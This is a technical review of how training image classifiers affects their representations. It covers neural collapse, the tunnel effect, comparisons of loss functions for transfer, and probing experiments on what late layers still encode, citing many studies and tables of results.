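Widening the gap between the correct logit and the others lowers cross-entropy more for photos the network is unsure about than for those it classifies confidently, so training favours treating all photos in a class alike. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats, and its "dog" logit exceeds its "cat" logit by 3 for one dog and by 7 for another. The losses are 0.049 and 0.001, which average 0.025. If the difference were 5 for both dogs, the average loss would be only 0.007. Weight decay penalises the large weights needed to raise the difference for every photo, so the network does better by moving its representations of the two dogs towards a common position. The same reasoning favours equal spacing between classes of equal size.

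This argument covers only differences that affect the logits. Cross-entropy does not directly penalize other differences, but weight decay can remove them, as it did in Zhang and Bottou's experiment, where it lowered a probe's accuracy on new classes by 20 points.

Mathematicians have proved that collapse is optimal in a simplified model that treats the representation of every training image as a free variable. A real network computes all its representations with the same weights, so it can't choose each one independently to minimize the loss. *CÆNL* (2026) notes that the model leaves out how a finite network learns its features. It also cites an analysis of a version with several layers, which found that an arrangement with fewer independent directions than the simplex is sometimes better than full collapse.

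Label smoothing, a common change to the training targets, strengthens the tendency. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it mixes these targets with a uniform distribution:

t′(c) = (1 − α) t(c) + α / K

With three classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.933 for the correct class and 0.033 for each of the others. The network's outputs match these targets only when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 3.33, so for a photo of a dog, "wolf" and "teapot" must get the same logit even if the dog looks like a wolf. With ordinary cross-entropy, a dog photo whose "dog" logit is 7 above "wolf" and 10 above "teapot" already has a loss below 0.001, so further training does little to even out the two gaps.

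In 2019 Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton reported that label smoothing pushes the class averages towards the corners of a regular simplex. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues cite this result and show with their own measurements that label smoothing reduces the spread within classes on ImageNet.

Training with ordinary cross-entropy usually stops well short of collapse. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, attribute this to the lengths of the representations and weights. A network can lower its loss by making its logits larger, without improving the angles between classes. It can also double the length of its representations and halve the final layer's weights, which leaves the logits unchanged but reduces the weight-decay penalty. For a ResNet-18 trained on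 CIFAR-100, they measured the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which the means spread evenly. A simplex of 100 classes has effective rank 99, but the network reached only 57.1, so some pairs of classes must have stayed closer together than others.

The conditions chosen by Papyan and colleagues made collapse more likely. They used the same number of photos for every class, trained for a long time and didn't use augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping each photo before showing it to the network. Their ResNet-152 reached 64.5% accuracy on new ImageNet photos, while the smaller ResNet-50 networks trained by Kornblith and colleagues reached 77.0%. Papyan and colleagues attribute better performance on new images to collapse. During the last phase of training, accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network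 and image collection, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. However, accuracy fell for two of the three networks trained on ImageNet.

Collapse on training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed the original finding for training images, but their ResNet-18 did not collapse in the same way on the CIFAR-10 test images. This matters because anyone who reuses a network applies it to new images.

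Even a tiny spread within a class can hold readable information. If a dog's coat colour moves one number in the representation by 0.001 and nothing else affects that number, a linear probe can multiply it by a large weight and identify the colour perfectly. Researchers therefore can't show that knowledge was lost by measuring the spread alone, and also have to test what they can still read from the representation.

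### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) ran such tests at every layer of a network. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a linear probe on the seventh of 19 layers already reached more than 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Inside the tunnel, the representations of images from the same class moved closer together, and the classes moved further apart. The rank of the representations, counted here as the number of directions with at least a thousandth of the variation of the strongest one, fell to about the number of classes.

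The tunnel barely changed the accuracy on the original ten classes, but it made features the network had computed that were useful for other classes harder to read. The researchers trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not seen. In most of their experiments, these probes worked best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse through the tunnel as the rank fell.

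Compression in the tunnel starts early in training, whereas the collapse that Papyan and colleagues describe happens in the final phase. In the VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. The tunnel layers then changed much less than the extractor, but resetting them to their initial weights sharply reduced the network's performance.

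The tunnel's length depended on the network's depth and the number of classes. In simple fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so adding layers after that only made it longer. More classes made the tunnel shorter because the network needed more layers before it. A ResNet-34 needed 20 layers to reach 95% of its final accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 29 layers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

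All of these networks were trained on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect persists under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and used 8,604 linear probes to test every layer on the original classes and on eight other image collections. They also changed the definition of the tunnel. In one of their networks, accuracy on new collections began to fall at layer 9, but Masarczyk and colleagues' definition placed the start of the tunnel at layer 14.

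Harun and colleagues instead measure accuracy on new data at the penultimate layer as a share of the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer allows 60% accuracy and the penultimate layer 45%, the network retains 75%. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% and had what the researchers call a strong tunnel. Only four retained 95% or more. The table gives the average share retained in their paired comparisons.

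| Comparison | Retained (%) |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 64.3 |
| With augmentation | 78.4 |
| VGG with 17 layers | 69.4 |
| VGG with 11 layers | 89.2 |
| VGG that shrinks small images from the first stage | 64.9 |
| VGG that keeps them at full size for two stages | 84.4 |

The number of classes had the largest effect. To separate it from the number of photos, the researchers kept the total at 10,000 photos and divided them among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Keeping 100 classes and raising the number of photos in each from 100 to 700 made much less difference. This agrees with the experiments on label granularity, where finer labels for the same photos produced better representations for other tasks.

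Image resolution had less effect on the share retained. Doubling the width and height from 32 to 64 pixels made no detectable difference, and increasing them to 224 made a small one. But higher resolution clearly improved a combined score for accuracy on old and new classes. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least.

The researchers also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes, some with self-supervised methods. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had only a weak one. Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor grows as the training images become more diverse and can take up the whole network. A strong tunnel is therefore common in deep networks trained on a few classes of small images, but we shouldn't expect one in every classifier.

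However, a network without a tunnel can still lack knowledge about the objects. The measure compares layers of the same network, so it detects only knowledge that the later layers suppress. A network in which no layer ever learned to distinguish two kinds of bird would also retain 100%.

The two groups also disagree about whether the tunnel layers hold anything specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, after which they trained a new classifier for the first five. It reached 74.4% when it used the extractor's output directly, but only 56.1% when that output first passed through the tunnel saved from the first task. Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the classifier reached 57.2% with the saved tunnel and 52.5% without it, so the later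 layers had evidently learned something useful in the larger task.

### Supervision collapse

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) use the term supervision collapse for the loss of any information that a network doesn't need for its training task. They trained a Prototypical Net on 712 ImageNet classes and examined how it represented photos from 130 others. This type of network averages the representations of a few labelled photos to find a centre for each class, then assigns a new photo to the nearest centre. For photos from the 130 new classes, they found the nine most similar representations among photos from both the old and the new classes. Only 5% of these neighbours came from the right class.

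Many of a photo's wrong neighbours came from the same training class. The network matched a knot with several Gila monsters, a bassoon with letter openers, and a screw with buckeyes, which are shiny brown nuts. The buckeye photos looked quite different from each other, since some showed a single nut and one showed a pile. Training had made their representations similar because they share a label, and the screw's representation was close to theirs, perhaps because of a superficial pattern that the network associates with buckeyes.

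The 5% figure is low but well above chance. The neighbours could come from any of 842 classes, so random choice would be right about 0.1% of the time if each class supplied equally many photos. In another test, networks of this type sorted photos from unseen ImageNet classes, choosing among about 20 classes on average. They were right about 50% of the time, compared with about 84% for an equivalent classifier trained on those same classes. A network that kept only the training class of an image would have trouble reaching 50% on unrelated classes, so Doersch and colleagues' suggestion that the networks represent nothing else is too strong. Some of the 34-point gap may also come from features that the first networks never learned, rather than from collapse.

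Nassar and colleagues use clip art to illustrate two forms of the problem. A classifier trained on ImageNet placed one drawing among photos of an irrelevant class that shared superficial patterns with it. It placed another drawing among images of a relevant class, but those images were not drawings, because the network did not account for the picture's style. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

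### Nine losses compared

Kornblith and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that compact classes can make a network less useful for other tasks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes for eight other collections of photos. To measure collapse they used an index of class separation:

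R² = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

The distance between two representations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The index is 0 if photos of the same class are no closer together than other photos, and 1 if all photos of a class have the same representation. The table shows results for five of the losses. All figures except class separation are accuracies in percent.

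| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| With label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| With a penalty on logits | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the representation and the class's weights, ignoring their lengths. It was 0.9 points more accurate on ImageNet than ordinary cross-entropy, but its frozen representation was 23.6 points less accurate at distinguishing car models. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses but the best representation for most of the other tasks. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy on those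 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

On ImageNet, the penalty on logits made classes more compact and lowered the probe's accuracy on cars by 12 points. Pezeshki and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to make a network rely on a digit's shape as well as its colour. A method that makes a network use more features for its own labels can therefore still give it a worse representation for other labels.

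Losses differ in many ways besides the class separation they produce, so the researchers also varied a single number within one loss. Cosine softmax divides the cosines by this number, called the temperature (τ), before computing probabilities. If the cosine for "dog" is 0.1 higher than the cosine for "wolf", a temperature of 0.01 makes "dog" about 22,000 times as probable as "wolf", while a temperature of 0.08 makes it only 3.5 times as probable. At the higher temperature, the network has to move the classes much further apart to give one class a high probability.

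| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Flowers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.24 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.56 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.69 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.77 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

As the temperature rose above 0.04, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but accuracy on cars fell by almost 20 points, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed the drop.

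Kornblith and colleagues compared the representations layer by layer and found that the choice of loss made a consistent difference only in the last third of the network. Fine-tuning retrains the whole network and changes these layers a great deal, which explains why it eliminated the gap on cars. After fine-tuning, networks first trained with cross-entropy averaged 86.2% across all eight tasks, compared with 85.1% for those first trained with cosine softmax. Most of the remaining gap came from SUN397, a collection of scenes, where cosine softmax was 6.5 points behind.

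Greater separation helped when the new task used the old classes. The researchers replaced the final layer and trained the new one to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 40,000 photos. Networks with compact classes did best, and those trained with ordinary cross-entropy did worst. The Pets column shows a weaker form of this effect, because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe compact representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training photos.

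Even the ordinary networks in this study were far from full collapse. Training with cross-entropy gave a class separation of only 0.35, and the index peaked early in training and then fell. Results from the long training runs of Papyan and colleagues therefore don't apply well to a typical ImageNet classifier, which may be reusable partly because its classes have not collapsed.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

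Compact classes help a network recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes. If all known images lie in a few tight groups, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall in the empty space between them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that, across the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse correlated with better detection of unfamiliar images (0.77) but worse probe accuracy on new classes (−0.60).

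They then designed networks with a separate part for each purpose. The main part, the encoder, has an extra term in its loss that pushes neighbouring representations apart. The next two layers, called the projector, have fixed weights with the geometry of a simplex, which encourage collapse. The table compares the two parts on eight other image collections. Spread is the researchers' measure of variation within classes. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

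| Network and layer | Spread | Error on new classes (%) | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| Vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three designs, the more collapsed layer was better at detecting unfamiliar images and worse for new classes. Detection was still poor, since even the best layer accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. This may be because an unfamiliar image can land inside a tight group, as the screw did among the buckeyes, as well as between groups.

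The design reduced the VGG17's error on new classes from 49.5% for an ordinary network to 41.9%, while error on the classes it was trained on rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%. Besides controlling collapse, the design replaced batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features using averages over the current batch of images. When batch normalisation was put back, the error on new classes was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. The spread within classes was also smaller with batch normalisation, so replacing it may work partly by limiting collapse, but the experiment can't separate this from the replacement's other effects. For the vision transformer, the whole design brought almost no improvement on new classes.

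### Why collapse can also help with new classes

Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter gave the main theoretical argument for the opposite view in 2022. They consider someone who has only a few labelled photos of each new class and assigns further photos to the nearest class average. This works well if each new class is compact compared with its distance from the others. For two classes with variances s₁² and s₂² and means a distance d apart, the relevant ratio is

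V = (s₁² + s₂²) / (2d²)

With variances of 4 and a distance of 4, V is 0.25. If the variances fall to 1 and the distance stays the same, V falls to 0.06, and even a single labelled photo is likely to lie close to its class mean. Galanti and colleagues treat the old and new classes as random draws from one large population of classes. They argue that a network that makes many of these classes compact will tend to make further classes from the same population compact as well.

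The argument fails if training halves the distance between two new classes along with the spread within them. The variances then fall to 1 and the distance to 2, so V is still 0.25. This can happen when the new classes differ in a feature that varied only within the old ones. A network trained to tell dogs from cars may compress differences in ear length because they don't affect either label. Two breeds of dog would then become more compact, but their means would also move closer together.

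*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that, for the method to work, a new class only has to be compact along the directions that separate the classes. If two breeds differ in ear length, variation in coat colour does no harm, so a network can keep that information and still support learning from a few examples. The paper develops this idea for self-supervised networks, which don't have the strong global collapse of supervised classifiers.

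Koromilas and colleagues go further and report that losses designed to produce collapse give better representations for other tasks. One of these losses, NONL, uses only angles. It pulls each class's weight vector towards the photos of that class in the current batch and pushes it away from the others. The researchers froze their networks and trained new linear classifiers for eight collections. The table gives the average score over the eight collections and the accuracy on cars.

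| Loss | Average | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Final layer fixed as a simplex | 54.6 | 9.8 |
| NormFace | 68.7 | 29.7 |
| NONL | 70.7 | 38.1 |

On CIFAR-100, NONL and the fixed simplex both produced representations closer to collapse than ordinary cross-entropy did, but NONL transferred better than cross-entropy and the fixed simplex transferred far worse. Something besides the degree of collapse in the last layer must therefore affect how well a network transfers. This comparison is indirect, because the researchers measured collapse in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the transfer tests used those datasets as new tasks and so must have involved other networks.

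NormFace is almost the same loss as the cosine softmax that did badly in the study by Kornblith and colleagues. The temperature could explain much of the disagreement. In that study, cosine softmax did slightly better on cars than ordinary cross-entropy at a temperature of 0.01, but less than half as well at 0.08. The baselines also differed. The cross-entropy networks of Koromilas and colleagues reached 25.9% on cars and 67.0% on pets, compared with 60.3% and 92.0% for those of Kornblith and colleagues. A new loss may improve a weak representation more easily than a strong one.

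Much of the wider dispute is about which classes are compact. The argument by Galanti and colleagues requires the new classes to be compact, while Papyan, Kornblith and their colleagues measured how spread out the old ones were. Compact old classes go with compact new ones when the new classes resemble a large and varied set of old classes, so the argument for collapse is strongest there. It is weakest when a network is trained on few classes and reused for a task that depends on different features. Masarczyk and colleagues, for example, used a network trained on ten classes to recognise ten others.

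The effect of collapse also depends on how people reuse the network. When they have only one or a few labelled photos per class, compactness helps because the class average is otherwise hard to estimate. A linear probe trained on thousands of labelled photos can learn to ignore irrelevant variation, and it benefits more from a representation that has kept many features. Collapse in the last layers matters less when people can fine-tune the whole network, because fine-tuning can rebuild those layers from the earlier ones.

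The argument in favor of collapse doesn't extend to new classes that subdivide an old one. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed representations may work poorly for such classes, and that their tests don't cover this case. If a network trained on the label "dog" had fully collapsed, a whippet and a greyhound would have the same penultimate representation, and a new final layer couldn't tell them apart no matter how many labelled photos it was trained on.

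## What a trained classifier still holds beyond its labels

Most classifiers never fully collapse, so their late layers can still hold information about an object beyond its label. Some of it even becomes easier to extract as the network learns to classify.

### Position, size and pose

In 2016, Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins, Najib Majaj and James DiCarlo tested whether later stages of visual processing lose information about an object's position, both in a network and in macaques. They might, because recognising a dog should not depend on where it stands in the picture. The researchers made 5,760 images from 3D models of 64 objects in eight categories, such as animals, boats and chairs. Each object had a random position, size and angle and appeared in front of an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category.

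*Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025), a set of lecture slides, presents results from a six-layer network trained only to categorise a separate set of photographs. The researchers then trained linear probes to read each property from each layer. Horizontal position, size and rotation became more readable from one layer to the next, just as the category did. Although nothing in the loss rewarded it, position also became more readable during training as the network got better at categorising, so random weights can't explain this gain.

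In the brain recordings too, the researchers could read every property better from IT, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, than from V4, an earlier stage. They estimated that a linear probe would need about 773 recording sites in IT to match people at naming an object's category, 918 to match them on its vertical position and 401 on its size. These figures are extrapolations, since the experiment had about 300 sites, according to slides from Stanford University. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) uses a different measure on macaque recordings and also finds that size and position are easier to read from V4 than from the pixels, and easier still from IT.

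The likely reason is that locating an object in a cluttered scene requires much of the same processing as recognising it. Suppose a probe estimates position by averaging the positions of all the bright pixels. For a white dog at column 30 of a black picture, it correctly gives 30. If the picture also has an equally bright window of the same size at column 200, it gives 115, where there is nothing. A probe using a later layer that responds to parts of dogs but not to windows would still give 30. The network has to separate the dog from the background to identify its category, and this also makes the dog's position readable. The same study supports this explanation: for plain striped patches, which don't need to be separated from a background, a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gave better estimates of position and orientation than V4 or IT.

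Pose can also help with recognition. A cup looks like a circle from above and roughly like a rectangle from the side, so a network that registers the viewpoint can interpret the outline better. Yamins suggests that the inferior temporal cortex (IT) infers the scene from the image, which would mean recovering the objects and their positions and angles.

Results from other networks trained on categories are more mixed. *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) studied networks that process each image over several time steps and sort images into 20 classes with 81.2% accuracy. The object's location, size and orientation were readable in every layer and became more so over time. But *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (2015) found that the lower layers of a pretrained convolutional classifier were better than the higher ones for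 estimating the pose of household objects on a turntable. Pose was still readable with about 63% accuracy from the two layers before the class scores. *Prune and distill* (2022) measured the information in single units of VGG-16. Information about several simpler image features peaked in early layers, while category information emerged late.

The differences may come from the images and the measurements. Objects on a turntable are easier to separate from their surroundings than objects pasted onto random photographs, so the early layers have less of a disadvantage. A property can also be weak in each unit but easy to read from thousands of units together. Architecture matters too, because a ResNet averages each feature over the whole picture before its penultimate layer. This removes most of the direct evidence of position, so the 2016 result may not hold in that layer.

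A network can learn to represent an object's position in a readable form without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues trained linear probes on DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, and on the same architecture with random weights. With the trained network, the probes explained 88% of the variation in object position, compared with at most 31% of the variation in animal position with the untrained one. *IRIS* (2026) reports that linear probes explained more than 95% of the variation in the orientation of striped patches in every layer of the vision transformers it tested, even where orientation no longer had much influence on which images the network represented as similar. Neither experiment isolates the effect of training on labels, so the evidence about classifiers has to come from the networks described above.

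### Rebuilding a photo from late layers

A probe tests one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox avoided this limitation by training networks to reconstruct the original photo from a classifier's representation. The classifier was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels. They kept its weights frozen and trained a separate reconstruction network for each layer.

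The reconstructions became blurrier with depth, but the colours and rough positions of the objects could be recovered from every layer. Even the class probabilities were enough to recover colours and rough outlines. The blur can indicate which details a representation leaves open, because the reconstruction networks were trained to minimise the squared error between their output and the photo. When a detail is left open, the output with the lowest expected error is an average of the possibilities, such as a grey smear where a dog's whiskers could point in many directions.

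A reconstruction can also contain details that the representation does not. The second network learns what photos usually look like, so it can make a lawn green even if the representation holds no information about colour. This knowledge helps less with a car, because cars of the same model come in many colours, and it doesn't explain how the network places an object in roughly the right part of the picture.

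Class probabilities can show more of what a photo looked like than the label can, because they are 999 independent numbers that vary between photos with the same label. A red car might get a slightly higher probability for "fire engine" and a white one for "ambulance". Dosovitskiy and Brox found that most of the information about the photo was in the small probabilities outside the top five classes. Full neural collapse would erase this information.

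### What the wrong classes reveal

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had already used these small probabilities in 2015. Their method, distillation, trains a small network to reproduce a large network's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities of wrong classes are often too small to affect the small network's loss, so both networks divide their logits by a temperature above 1, which makes the probabilities more even.

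Suppose the large network gives a dog photo logits of 10 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and −2 for "teapot". The table shows how a higher temperature brings out the similarity between dogs and wolves.

| Temperature | Dog | Wolf | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

Even at the ordinary temperature, the network gives "wolf" about 400 times the probability of "teapot", although its labels contained no ranking of the wrong classes. It does so because dogs and wolves share many of the features it uses.

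Hinton and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a small one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected its general tendency to give "3" too low a score, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

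This knowledge depends on how the large network was trained. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in 2019 that distillation works less well when the large network was trained with label smoothing, even if label smoothing made that network more accurate. This fits with how label smoothing pushes the logits of all wrong classes towards the same value.

The experiments show that a classifier learns relations between its classes that no single label contains. They don't show that it distinguishes members of a class, such as a young dog and an old one, unless their differences also affect how much they resemble other classes.

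### Features that the last layer ignores

A network can also contain features that would improve its answers but have too little weight in the last layer. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson looked for such features in networks that relied on backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. They then froze every layer but the last and retrained that one on held-out photos, a few hundred at a time, with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

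Suppose two numbers describe each photo. The background response is 2 for water and −2 for land, and the bird response is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0.2, a waterbird on land scores −2 + 0.2 = −1.8, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced photos the background doesn't predict the label, so retraining the last layer on them shifts the weight to the bird response without changing the representation. With weights of 0 and 1, the same photo scores 1, and the network correctly classifies it as a waterbird.

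On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 75% to 93%. On the celebrity photos sorted by hair colour, it raised accuracy on the worst group from about 47% to 88%. Overall accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the networks relied less on the usual pairings. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer made networks trained on ImageNet depend less on background and texture.

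These features were present but unused. Experiments that measure only a network's answers can therefore miss what it has learned. Shah and colleagues had concluded that networks trained on pictures joining a digit and a vehicle ignore the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test and found that a new last layer could often identify the vehicle from a network's representation, even though the network's own answers followed the digit.

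Earlier training may explain part of the result for the birds and the celebrities. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has dozens of bird classes. The retraining also needs photos in which the object and background aren't linked, and someone has to know about the link to collect them. A new last layer also can't recover features the network never computed, such as those that Zhang and Bottou could add only by joining the network to others.

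### Traces of the camera

Classifiers can even retain information that people can't see. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint patterns in the pixels, for example when JPEG compression discards detail to save space. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether linear probes can read these traces from image networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the probes' accuracy for that network in percent. In the last column, its training also included random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring.

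| Property | Guessing at random | Usual training | With extra changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of JPEG compression (6 levels) | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Amount of resizing (3 levels) | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Camera maker (9) | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Aperture of the lens (17 settings) | 5.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |

The traces also influence which photos the network represents as similar. The researchers classified each test photo by its nearest neighbours, once when photos of the correct class shared its compression and once when photos of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the two cases, a modest effect which shows that the compression can interfere with recognising the object.

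According to Stojnić and colleagues, networks use the traces as a shortcut to the label, because people tend to photograph or process different subjects in different ways. The association between compression and class is only 0.047 in the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but they also differed in other ways.

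A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers recompressed each training photo with one of 22 settings and varied how closely the setting depended on the photo's class. When the setting was random, a probe on the trained ResNet-50 could identify it barely better than chance. As the link between setting and class became stronger, compression became easier to identify, and so did resizing, camera maker and aperture. Networks trained on photos with a strong link were worse at recognising objects in ordinary photos.

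In the network with ordinary training, the trace was most readable after the third of five blocks and then faded, while in the network trained with a strong link, it kept getting more readable through the last block. Early layers therefore pick up the trace in both cases, but whether later layers preserve it depends on how much it helps predict the label.

This evidence partly supports the claim that training discards information the labels don't require. The network retains information about position even though position doesn't predict the category, probably because it uses position in intermediate steps. Information about compression remains in the final representation mainly because compression slightly predicts the category, and it nearly disappears when there is no such correlation.

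For camera settings, the researchers tested their explanation only on networks trained with captions. Among about 40 million captioned photos with camera data, photos of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. The camera more easily skewed the results of networks trained on photos with stronger links between subject and camera settings, but the settings weren't consistently easier to read from those networks. For networks trained on labels, the direct evidence covers compression and resizing.

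A small correction after training can reduce the effect. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to the frozen ResNet-50 and trained it to make the compression harder for a probe to detect. The probe's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 31.2% and the interference fell from 2.7 points to 0.8, while accuracy on objects fell by only one point.

### The colour of a grey banana

A network trained on colour photos of bananas could learn that bananas are typically yellow, even though the label "banana" doesn't include a colour. For *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected photos of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour. They converted the photos to grey, evened out their brightness and trained linear probes to choose the object's usual colour from ten options. They trained the probes on some kinds of object and tested them on others,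 so the probes couldn't simply memorise that bananas are yellow.

Of the five networks the researchers tested, only Swin-V2 appears to have learned from class labels, since *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) lists the same version as supervised. The network's name indicates that its labels came from the full ImageNet. The probe on its best layer was right for 40.2% of the objects, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour and about 77% for the original colour photos. The two networks trained on text and the two self-supervised ones reached between 40.3% and 43.8%. These differences are within the margin of error, so training on labels was no clear disadvantage here.

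Leftover brightness patterns are an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues also used photos of objects in false colours, such as a blue strawberry. After conversion to grey, probes could still identify the typical colour but not the false one, although the researchers report this only as an average over the five networks. The probes probably relied on the kind of object. In roughly 55% to 65% of cases, the colour predicted from the later layers of Swin-V2 and three of the other networks was right for the object that a second probe identified. The researchers didn't compare the networks with untrained ones or test whether the networks use this knowledge to classify anything.

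Ehab and colleagues studied a separate matter, sensitivity to visible colour, by testing whether 52 networks, 40 of them trained on labels, tell similar colours apart as people do. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours that people can't distinguish from it and 250 that they can. They then measured how far the indistinguishable colours overlapped with the 250 colours closest to the reference in the network's representation. The best network scored about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. But choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would give about 0.33 by the same formula, so the scores are hard to interpret and are weak evidence that label training removes colour, particularly since Dosovitskiy and Brox could recover colour from class probabilities.

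### Which properties survive

The table covers networks trained on labels and omits overwriting, because none of these experiments compared the information a network held before and after training on a new task.

| Property | Layers where it survives | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position, size and pose in a cluttered scene | More readable in each later layer of the six-layer network | None in the layers tested |
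| Pose of an object on a turntable | Most readable in lower layers, still readable just before the class scores | Weaker in late layers, but suppression is unproven without an untrained network |
| Colours and rough position of objects | All layers of AlexNet; colours and rough outlines even in the class probabilities | No complete loss, though fine detail fades |
| Similarity between classes | Probabilities of the wrong classes | None, but the predicted label alone hides it |
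| The bird, when the network relies on the background | Penultimate layer | Unused, or given too little weight |
| Compression that predicts the class slightly | Strongest in the middle, weaker at the end | Partly suppressed in late layers, with the rest still affecting similarity |
| Compression that doesn't predict the class | Almost unreadable in the final representation | Suppressed or never learned, which the experiment can't separate |
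| Typical colour of an object in a grey photo | Best in the middle layers of Swin-V2 | None shown, and its use is untested |

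## How retraining a broadly trained network for one task overwrites what it knew

Fine-tuning a broadly trained network to classify cat and dog breeds usually produces a better classifier than training from random weights. But the fine-tuned network may be much worse at recognising food, vehicles or drawings, even if it recognised them well before.

### Why new training changes old answers

Most of a network's weights affect its response to most images, so changing them to correct the answer for one photo also changes the answers for others.

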